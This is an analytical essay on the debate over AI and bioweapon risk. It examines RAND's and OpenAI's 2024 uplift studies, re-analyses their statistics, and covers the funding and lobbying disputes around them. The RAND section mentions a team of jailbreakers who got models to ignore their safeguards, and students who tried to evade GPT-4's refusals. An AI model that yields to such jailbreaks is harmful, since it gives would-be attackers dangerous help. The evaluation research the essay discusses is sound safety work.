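That September, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that existing AI models could already help non-state groups design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He expected that, without safeguards, a single person would eventually be able to kill millions. Unlike Amodei two months earlier, he did not say that this help was still incomplete and unreliable. He cited no experiment, and the only earlier work he referred to was testimony by Matheny.

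His claim is hard to test as worded, because a search engine also assists an attacker in some sense. But senators would naturally have taken him to mean that the models made an attack easier than before, and no public measurement supported that. This is a good example for critics who say that advocates exaggerated.

Alstott's recommendations are more informative about his motives. He asked for six things:

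- Owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, should report them to the government and check who is using them.
- Developers should protect the most powerful models from theft, with a possible threshold of 10^26 operations in training, several times more than any existing system had needed.
- Independent assessors should examine those models before, during and after training, and the unsafe ones could be held back.
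- Companies and government should have a legally protected way to share safety problems.
- Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, should check their customers.
- Suppliers should screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The last two measures, like the DNA screening that Soice and colleagues proposed, help only with biology, which counts against the charge of pretext. The measures on computing and models would help against both biological attacks and an AI that escapes control. Alstott was fairly open about this, listing "progressively more general intelligence" as a threat alongside biological and nuclear weapons. He did not use the word "existential" in his written statement, though Bordelon summarised the testimony as being about existential risks.

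Bordelon wrote that the message had gotten through, and quoted Senator Mitt Romney, who said that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) suggests a smaller effect. Before any witness spoke, Romney placed himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI", and Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, raised the danger that AI could help terrorists with unconventional weapons. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies then warned that cheap gene editing was putting dangerous pathogens within reach of small groups, an argument that didn't depend on AI. The choice of witnesses is better evidence of the foundation's influence. One of the three came from RAND and another from Georgetown University's Center for Security and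 Emerging Technology, which by Bordelon's count had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy.

### RAND, the executive order and the House letter

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That December, Bordelon wrote in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that RAND had played a crucial role in drafting it. The fullest account from RAND's critics is a letter Cruz sent to Matheny in September 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged a few days before the signing that RAND had helped draft the order. A RAND spokesperson then described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, whereas Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers the safety of powerful models. Cruz took most of this from Politico, so his letter is not independent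 confirmation. The spokesperson and Politico agree that RAND helped with the order and differ only on how much.

Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. This looks too strong. By Cruz's own description, section 4 required developers to send the government their records and safety evaluations, which is weaker than requiring an independent review that could hold a model back. The order's rule on synthetic DNA applied only to federally funded researchers, whereas Alstott wanted screening for everyone. The overlap is still large enough to support the claim that RAND influenced the order.

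Cruz interpreted that influence very differently from the academic critics in Bordelon's articles. He thought the administration was using AI safety as an excuse to spy on Americans and control what they say, and that RAND had helped because it had ties to big AI companies and had earlier worked on disinformation for the government. The critics feared that the same network would keep Congress from dealing with bias and misinformation. Both camps looked at much the same grants and appointments and inferred nearly opposite motives, which suggests that they did not get those motives from the records.

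On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee stayed closer to the evidence in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up the AI Safety Institute under Biden's order. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a release from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signers. They objected that NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety without announcing a competition for the money, as Bordelon reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They also complained that outside groups in the field often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

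The lawmakers did not name the groups that NIST meant to fund. The claim that RAND was one of them rests on two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company who may have had a commercial interest. A spokeswoman for the committee's chairman would neither confirm nor deny the claim, and RAND did not respond to the question. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had decided nothing. The letter's footnotes cite a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. The lawmakers complained about the quality of the research and the fairness of the funding, and both complaints could apply to a completely sincere institute.

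### Complaints from biosecurity researchers

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, gave Bordelon the most specific account of how the money affected research. She had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which receives extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. She said her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant neglecting other subjects, explicitly to win more grants. This account is first-hand and given under her own name. Her other remarks, such as that effective altruism is a "cult" whose members like to go by three initials, are opinion or gossip.

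The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016. It added that it did not direct its work toward existential threats, and that its one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology had not covered them or used the foundation's money. Much of Connell's claim could still be true, because she had spoken of catastrophic risks, a much wider category than existential ones, and a centre that already studied large epidemics could have focused on them more to please a donor. Bordelon named no second witness, so the reporting does not settle whether Connell or the centre is right.

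If Connell is right, Open Philanthropy's money pulled biologists away from ordinary public health problems and toward the worst epidemics imaginable. That would have distorted the field, but it would also mean that the foundation wanted more work on biological catastrophe. It is hard to see why a funder with no real interest in biology would want that from a health security centre, especially before anyone worried about chatbots.

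Several other researchers spoke anonymously because they feared for their funding. One called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Another said that people kept repeating the message until policymakers took the danger for granted, and that the field had skipped research on whether there is any risk. Two biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise the biological danger. Theirs is a professional judgement about published work, which others can check. The first two statements describe Washington as the speakers saw it, and nobody can assess what they were in a position to see. Their fear of losing grants is also relevant, because when critics keep quiet to protect their funding, the public debate looks more united than the field is.

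Raji was angry about a study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy, which suggested that language models could greatly speed up the making of biological weapons. Bordelon didn't identify the study. Raji said anyone could find the same material on Google, which is essentially 1a3orn's complaint about substitutes. Like 1a3orn, she was judging the published research. She had not run a comparison, and her objection was to the evidence, not to anyone's sincerity.

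Émile Torres, a philosopher who had left effective altruism a little over five years earlier, comes closest to giving an insider's account of a strategy. Torres recalled many conversations in the movement about how to get officials and politicians "to take seriously this notion of existential risk". Torres witnessed those conversations but acknowledged having since lost touch with what went on behind the scenes, so the claim that the movement later succeeded in "infiltrating" Washington is not first-hand.

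The recollection shows that people in the movement wanted political influence and discussed how to get it, as people in most political movements do. But the aim Torres described was to make officials believe in existential risk, and the quotation doesn't mention biology. A plan to hide concern about extinction behind warnings about pandemics would be nearly the opposite. Torres also said that these people "literally believe that they're saving the world", and Representative Ted Lieu, who was sceptical of the warnings, thought that the people in the industry who gave them were sincere. These remarks are some evidence against a charge of cynicism, but weaker evidence against the pretext charge, which accepts that the fear of extinction is sincere and doubts only the fear of biological attack.

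### What a pretender would have paid for

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered critics by telling Politico that people had dismissed the foundation's earlier work on pandemics as speculative, and that when COVID came it wished it had done more sooner. He said that data on catastrophes that haven't happened will always be scarce, which doesn't make the concern unfounded, and that experts disagree about existential risk from AI. Levine denied that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. These denials are weak evidence by themselves, since an insincere funder would issue them too, but Berger's claim that the foundation worked on pandemics before COVID can be checked.

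Nearly everything Bordelon documented is consistent with two different motives, so it can't establish which one the foundation had. A foundation that feared both engineered pandemics and AI that escapes control would give money to RAND, put fellows in Senate offices and prefer to hire people who share its worries. A foundation that feared only the AI, and talked about pandemics because senators would listen, would do the same.

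Open Philanthropy was funding the Johns Hopkins centre by 2016 and gave RAND at least $10 million for biosecurity in 2023. A funder using biology only as a pretext would have had no reason to fund pandemic research that lawmakers never hear about, or to start years before language models made the argument possible. Open Philanthropy's concern about biology is therefore unlikely to have been invented, but its spending does not explain why particular advocates chose to stress biology when they spoke to Congress.

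The records support the charge of influence. The foundation paid people who advised lawmakers, and it financed an institute that helped write an executive order. If Connell's account is accurate, its money also affected which questions biologists worked on. None of this required anyone to say something they didn't believe. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is critical of the same network. Even so, it cautioned that Matheny's ties to the Georgetown centre while he was in government did not mean the centre's donors dictated his opinions.

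Funding can also affect which results get published, and that would be more serious than influencing the choice of topics. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in April 2024, after RAND published a null result on the danger that Alstott had described to the Senate.

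## The controlled planning studies of early 2024

RAND began its controlled study in the summer of 2023 and published it in two parts. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), an interim report released that October, described the method and some preliminary findings. Language models had generated concerning text, but the report left the effect on a real attack to future research. RAND's newsletter that month, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), raised the possibility that the kind of attack that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI. According to the trade site DailyAI, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the interim report oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon, and asked whether someone with a chatbot's instructions would know how to do the lab work.

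Like the classroom exercise and the hackathon, the interim report included no comparison with using the internet alone. A study with that comparison came out in January 2024, and OpenAI published a second six days later.

### Twelve teams of pretend terrorists

RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), gave results for 12 teams of three people who played terrorists planning a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the teams to these conditions at random. It did not name the models because it didn't want readers to draw conclusions about particular products.

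Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan. That was far more time than the one-hour classroom exercise or the three-hour hackathon allowed. The teams could use only English-language sources and couldn't use printed books or the dark web. Their members weren't novices, and RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models.

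Four experts in biology and four in security then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored separately at first, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final scores. The biologists judged whether the biology would work, and the security experts judged whether the operation would. RAND combined the two scores into a viability score by taking the square root of their product. A plan with two 3s gets a 3, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets only 2.2, which makes sense because good logistics can't make up for hopeless biology.

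| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday cult | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Domestic terrorists | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Regional terrorist faction | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Private military company | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on average than teams with only the internet (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Together, the LLM teams scored 0.22 points lower (p = 0.64). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the model had no effect. All three p-values are well above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a result statistically significant.

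None of the 12 plans was satisfactory, either. The best scored 5.11 on RAND's scale, where a satisfactory plan starts at 7.

The closest result to a positive finding was in the security experts' scores. LLM A's teams beat the internet-only teams in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, with an average advantage of 0.88 points (p = 0.14). But their biology scores were half a point lower, and when researchers make several comparisons, one will often look promising by chance.

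### How much the scores rule out

A 95 percent confidence interval is more useful here than a p-value because it gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. RAND published no such intervals, so those that follow are approximations calculated from its published figures.

For LLM A, a p-value of 0.87 corresponds to a difference of about 0.164 standard errors. (The standard error measures how much a difference would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment.) The difference was 0.12 points, so one standard error is 0.12 ÷ 0.164, or about 0.73 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.12, from roughly −1.3 to +1.6. This interval is too narrow because it relies on the normal curve, and there were only four teams on each side. The t-distribution, which allows for small samples, gives wider intervals when applied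 to the individual team scores.

| Comparison with internet only | Difference | Approximate standard error | 95% interval, normal curve | 95% interval, t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM A | +0.12 | 0.73 | −1.3 to +1.6 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| LLM B | −0.56 | 0.49 | −1.5 to +0.4 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Both models | −0.22 | 0.47 | −1.1 to +0.7 | −1.2 to +0.8 |

LLM A might have improved the plans by one and a half points or more, or made them worse by nearly as much. Twelve teams are too few to prove that the models gave no help.

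The study is still fairly good evidence that these models, with their safeguards on, did not enable an ordinary planning team to produce a workable plan. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, so a model would have had to add about 3.5 points to bring the average plan up to satisfactory, and even the widest interval for the models' effect reaches only 2 points. The study is much weaker evidence against a moderate improvement.

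Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 points, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Both estimates look a little optimistic. A result would become significant at a difference of roughly 1.0, so if the true difference were 1.0, the study would have had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting it. The true difference would have to be about 1.3 or 1.4 points to give the study the standard 80 percent chance. The test statistic for the pooled result was 0.49 and needed to be about 2. Because it grows with the square root of the number of teams, quadrupling it would take about sixteen times as many teams, or nearly 200.

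*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023, which is a strong claim to base on a null result. It also acknowledged that the study "did not measure the distance" between what the models could do and what planning an attack requires, so the next generation might have closed the gap, or no language model ever would. The paper correctly said that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but people who quoted the headline finding often left this out.

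### What the teams did with the models

According to the chat logs and interviews, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. One team said that it saved time but contained nothing that wasn't already in the literature. LLM B discussed an attack more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down.

The LLM B team in the doomsday cult scenario said that they had got the information they needed. Their plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12. One team proves little, but its result is a reason not to rely on users' own impressions, such as the hackathon participants' praise for the unrestricted Llama 2.

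RAND's researchers read all the logs and found several answers that they called "unfortunate". They judged that these generally repeated what was already available online, and they found no answer that gave a team critical information it would otherwise have lacked. This is evidence for 1a3orn's view that people can substitute the internet for a model, and it depends on the researchers' judgement rather than the number of teams. It isn't evidence against the SecureBio author's argument that a model is useful as a cheap tutor.

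RAND also ran three extra teams in the regional terrorist scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and each got one of the models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 plans. Of the teams in the study, these two were the most like the novices Amodei and others had warned about. RAND had no similar team with only the internet, so it is unknown how much the models helped them.

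The third extra team was made up of people very good at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. RAND added it after seeing the other teams struggle with refusals. Its plan scored highest, at 5.24, but the score is not quite comparable with the others because only four experts judged the plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers found from the logs that the team had carefully read published papers on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give organisms new or stronger abilities, and that neither jailbreaking nor the model explained the result. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the academic literature was a more reliable source for an attacker than the chatbots were, and perhaps a more worrying one.

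They also concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Large differences between teams make a small effect of the model hard to detect. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and scored 2.99, the lowest of the four teams in its group. In a group that small, one low score can noticeably change the average.

Critics who saw RAND as part of a campaign have to explain the study's origins. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thanked Jeff Alstott, who had warned the Senate about existing models the previous September, for overseeing the research portfolio that included the study. They also engaged with RAND's critics, citing the House Science Committee's letter on the need for better methods and noting that one team's complaint that the information was already public resembled what Deborah Raji had told Politico.

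RAND's decision to run a study with a proper control group and then publish this result fits badly with 1a3orn's darker hypothesis, in which funders got research that was just good enough for a footnote. An institute that cared only about frightening lawmakers would seem to have little reason to do either. The evidence isn't conclusive, because RAND had announced the study in October and dropping it quietly would have been awkward. Publishing an inconvenient result also doesn't reveal what Alstott privately believed in September.

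### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger experiment with individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 experts with biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, again chosen at random, had only the internet and the other half also had GPT-4, so each of the four conditions had 25 people.

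Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage that OpenAI distinguished in making a biological threat: coming up with the idea, acquiring the materials, producing enough of the agent, formulating it and releasing it. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and most people needed about three. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI's study and RAND's are not fully independent, because Gryphon had also supplied 18 of the 45 red-teamers and two of the judges in RAND's study, and Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, was one of OpenAI's authors.

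The experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. OpenAI gave the students only the ordinary version, for security reasons, and the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

With GPT-4, average accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10 rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, which measured how much of the necessary detail an answer included, rose by 0.82 and 0.41. The model didn't save people time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant.

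The study can't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The students' smaller gain could be due to their lack of knowledge, the refusals, or chance. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so they don't represent novices well. The completeness scores are also flawed, as OpenAI pointed out, because language models write long answers, while a person using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

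Like RAND, OpenAI was struck by how much was already online. Step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice for dangerous agents were easier to find than it had expected. Since biological terrorism is still rare, OpenAI reasoned that the main obstacle was probably something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or real expertise. This is essentially 1a3orn's blocker principle, though OpenAI had a stake in the opposite view if it wanted biology to justify strict rules.

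### Gary Marcus and the footnote

A footnote in OpenAI's paper led to a dispute over whether the result was null. OpenAI wrote there that if it had tested only total accuracy, "this difference would be statistically significant". It didn't specify whether it meant the difference for experts or for students, but it more likely meant the experts' gain of 0.88.

The explanation is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Without it, a researcher who runs 20 tests at the 0.05 level will on average get one significant result by chance, even if there are no real effects. OpenAI made one comparison for each combination of two groups of people, five tasks and five measures, or 50 in total. If OpenAI counted all of them, each p-value had to be below 0.001 (0.05 ÷ 50).

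Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued in his newsletter that this was the wrong test. The correction is meant for cases where someone tries many comparisons with no particular hypothesis, he wrote. Here, OpenAI had one obvious question in advance, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and a simple test of it gives a significant result. He thought OpenAI had underreported the danger, probably by accident.

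This is a strong objection, and OpenAI's own paper partly supports it. OpenAI wrote that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger could do far more harm. It then applied a correction that makes missed dangers more likely. Still, OpenAI could have chosen to emphasise any of several results, and the correction is meant to guard against choosing total accuracy after seeing the data. Marcus asked for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, one that the researchers commit to before collecting any data. Until someone runs that study, it is fairest to say that the experts' result suggests a modest uplift but does not establish one.

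He was right that a null result can't prove the absence of an effect, and that 25 people per condition is very few. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts in the group with GPT-4 than in the group without it scored at least 8 out of 10. He compared this to tossing five coins and getting tails each time, which has a probability of 1 in 32. That comparison treats the five results as independent, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few unusually able people, they would have raised the numbers on several tasks at once.

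Marcus's most alarming figure was that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on the formulation task, against one of 25 without it. He presented it as one possible reading of the data that GPT-4 made success four times as likely. But the numbers are very small. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded anyway, randomly dividing all 50 into two equal groups would still put at least four of the five in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

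He also complained that OpenAI had not said which test it used, but OpenAI did so in its appendix. It used one-sided t-tests, which look only for improvement, and a second kind of test as a check. Using one-sided tests made uplift easier to find, which somewhat offsets the severity of the correction.

### What 25 people per group can detect

OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. A standard approximation shows how large. With a 0.05 threshold and an 80 percent chance of success, the smallest detectable difference between two equal groups, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary), is

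d ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. For n = 25 this gives 2.80 × 0.283, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

A difference that big would put the average person with a model above nearly 80 percent of the people without one. An effect of half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call medium, would be statistically significant only about 40 percent of the time. Detecting it reliably takes about 64 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes nearly 400.

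These figures are for a single two-sided test. OpenAI's one-sided tests would lower the detectable effect to about 0.7 standard deviations without a correction. If the correction covered all 50 comparisons, the detectable effect would rise to about 1.1 standard deviations, and the chance of detecting a medium effect on any one comparison would fall below 10 percent. A medium-sized boost for experts could therefore easily have gone undetected on every task, so the lack of any significant individual difference is only weak evidence against one.

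More participants would have helped, but OpenAI had a reason for stopping at 100 that few other fields share. Everyone who takes such a test learns something about making biological threats. The company wanted to be able to repeat the experiment on later models, and other developers might run their own, so it tried to expose as few people as possible. This is a legitimate use of the information hazard argument, which can justify a small sample but not a missing control group.

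### From a written answer to a weapon

Matthew Walsh (2024) examined both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March and thought that both organisations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, although it had tested only planning. OpenAI had written about accuracy in "biological threat creation", although no one in its study had created anything. Because both were planning studies, their scores would also exclude any help a model might give someone whose experiment was failing.

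He also objected to turning long documents into single numbers. Two plans may score 3 for different reasons, and knowing which mistakes people make with and without a model would be useful to anyone trying to stop such plans. In OpenAI's scheme, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in the same part of the task. The rule is realistic, because a failed first step usually ruins the rest, but it would make a model that was excellent on the later steps and poor on the first look useless.

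Walsh got two details wrong. He wrote that OpenAI used just one threat scenario and that its results might therefore not generalise, but OpenAI said that each of its five tasks involved a different process and a different biological agent, so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish. As a result, the scores don't show whether anyone could have put together a complete plan, as RAND's teams had to. Walsh also attributed the jailbreaking team's success to reading the literature about language models, when RAND had credited the literature on gain-of-function research. RAND's explanation gives more reason to worry about published biology, and less to worry about chatbots, than Walsh's does.

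Safeguards limit RAND's study more than OpenAI's. Mouton and colleagues tested models that refused many questions, and said they had not examined fine-tuned models or models without guardrails. Their results therefore don't address the main worry about open-weight models, that anyone can remove the safeguards. OpenAI did test a model that didn't refuse, but only with experts, and the larger gain appeared in that group. Neither study tested novices with an unrestricted model, the combination that mattered most for the policy argument.

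Walsh explained why better evidence would be hard to get. When an AI company pays for a test of its own product, readers will suspect a conflict of interest. An outside institute avoids that suspicion but may not get access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. OpenAI had the right model but also a commercial interest in the result, while RAND was more independent of the companies but could use only what they allowed. OpenAI's interest could have biased its analysis in either direction. A company wants its product to look safe, and by Marcus's account OpenAI's analysis erred in that direction. A company that wanted to frighten Congress into burdening its smaller rivals would have had good reason to put the significant result in the headline, but OpenAI put it in a footnote.

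RAND used models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from that June, without web browsing or other tools. Their null results therefore can't refute Amodei's forecast about 2025 and 2026. They were a better test of Alstott's statement about the models that already existed, and they gave that statement no support. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), written for RAND, argued that newer models could already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. The scores from January 2024 can't settle whether that was right, which depends on evidence from the newer models, including the later laboratory trials.

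## From a null result to a claim about motive

Critics of the biorisk warnings cited RAND's result within about a week, and OpenAI's soon after. Most used the studies to argue that the warnings were wrong or overblown. Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print that the people who gave the warnings must have had another aim because the models hadn't helped. But readers can easily draw that conclusion themselves when a writer puts a null result about biology next to a complaint about people who fear extinction.

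### What critics did with the results

*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an item in The Batch, the newsletter of AI researcher Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, summarised OpenAI's experiment and called the result "a welcome antidote" to the anxiety that "AI alarmists" had spread with scenarios such as human extinction. An experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people answer questions about biological weapons provides little evidence about whether an AI could escape human control. The item also claimed that GPT-4 was no more likely than a web search to help someone build a weapon, which is more than a null result from a small study can show. It accused the alarmists of "unfounded fears", which implies that they were mistaken but not that they were insincere.

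*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, drew a lesson about lawmaking. It claimed that experts had made an "about-face", warning in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy and deciding in 2024 that they wouldn't. It quoted Amodei's forecast about the next few years and answered it with RAND's finding about the "current generation" of models, although the two are compatible. A real about-face would have counted against the pretext charge, because sincere people change their minds when the evidence changes.

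DailyAI (2024) wrote that RAND's final report had "confirmed" Yann LeCun's view of the interim one. But LeCun had asked about laboratory work, and RAND tested only planning.

LeCun also made a claim about motives, unrelated to uplift studies. According to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, he told Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. This is the accusation about protection from competitors, and it could be true even if Hinton, Bengio and Russell were sincere.

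In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the warnings without questioning anyone's motives. They wrote that behind "the alarmism" they had found very little evidence that open language models help attackers more than closed models or ordinary tools do. They cited RAND's study but described its models as open, although RAND had not named them. On the warnings' effect, they complained that remote dangers such as bioterrorism and extinction "skew the policy debate".

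That September, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) criticised "hype" about AI and biological weapons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an article that the US State Department sponsored. They called the anticipated risk "hypothetical" but did not mention either experiment by name. They argued mainly from the history of weapons programmes, in which learning to handle living organisms was a bigger obstacle than obtaining them. They shared the concern about biology and worried that the attention to AI would draw people away from other biological threats, so it would be strange to read their article as an attack on that concern.

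### Asking for evidence without asking about motives

A critic can reject a claim about biorisk without any opinion about the person who made it. Kapoor and colleagues provided a way to do this in February 2024 with their six questions about marginal risk. For a novice who wants to use a chatbot to plan an attack, the answers at the time would have been roughly these:

- **Threat:** a person with little training and few resources, who wants instructions.
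- **Risk without the model:** low but not zero, since biological attacks are rare and much of the information is already online.
- **Existing defences:** some suppliers screen DNA orders, and the laboratory work is hard.
- **Evidence of added risk:** two null results, both from small planning studies.
- **Ease of defending against the added risk:** fairly good if governments can control materials and equipment, and poor if the only defence is keeping information secret.
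- **Assumptions:** that models don't improve much, and that planning studies are a good guide to real attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues covered most of this in a footnote. They cited both null results there, but thought it mattered more that information might not be the main barrier, in which case the best defences would come later in the process. They also found no evidence of marginal risk in the hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues.

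The framework can also show that a danger is real. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images, they concluded that open models add considerable risk, because the models can be adapted to depict a particular person and the available defences are weak. They found the added risk was low for software that searches for security flaws.

RAND and OpenAI compared a model plus the internet with the internet alone. Neither measured how much more dangerous a model with published weights would be than a closed one, which someone deciding whether to publish the weights also needs to know. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot handle dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, so their conclusions are not evidence about the risk of extinction.

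Some of the paper's authors worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open models. Anyone who dismisses biosecurity research because of who funded it should be equally suspicious of this paper. Checking whether the six questions are good ones is more useful, because their quality doesn't depend on who employed their authors.

That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in a report that President Biden's executive order had required. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. That recommendation would be odd if, as some critics believed, people who wanted such restrictions had captured the administration's AI policy.

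NTIA's *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons, is not quite consistent. It first calls the comparison with search engines unclear, citing RAND, but later claims that no current model, open or closed, offers uplift over what is available on the internet. "Unclear" is the better summary of the evidence. NTIA also expected that future models might be more dangerous if they got much better at multi-step reasoning or if developers trained them on confidential data. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's warning that it is "difficult to extrapolate" from current evidence. NTIA wanted the government to gather more evidence and made no claim about why anyone had warned about biology.

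### The fight over SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, the same arguments became part of the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to prevent it. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) described it as a bill against misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents often associated it with the end of the world instead, as in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

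Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of problems such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties or help create weapons. In a footnote, she cited Kapoor and colleagues for this claim, and their paper cited the two null results in a footnote, so those results entered her argument only indirectly.

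Lofgren treated weapons that could cause mass casualties as an example of existential risk, but an attack could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's survival. She also raised two objections that don't depend on how much GPT-4 helped anyone: the bill relied on safety tests that didn't exist yet, and it would discourage companies from releasing open models.

She wrote that she was "confident of the good intentions" behind the bill, and did not accuse Wiener of hiding anything. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), another opponent, had told him five days earlier that it was confident he meant to protect Californians. It is easy to be polite in a letter, so this doesn't prove what either privately thought, but both were prominent opponents who could have alleged a pretext and did not.

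Wiener answered on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers", and wrote that whatever people thought of *Terminator* scenarios, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". The dangers he named were new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids and banks, which he called catastrophic "though not necessarily existential".

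For evidence on biology, he cited press reports that current models were getting close to a dangerous level, a prediction by Kevin Esvelt, Amodei's testimony and OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. He did not mention that OpenAI had since run an experiment with GPT-4 and found at most a mild uplift. Critics who say that advocates overstated the evidence can fairly cite this omission. But it is poor evidence of a hidden motive, because even sincere politicians seldom volunteer evidence against a bill they are defending.

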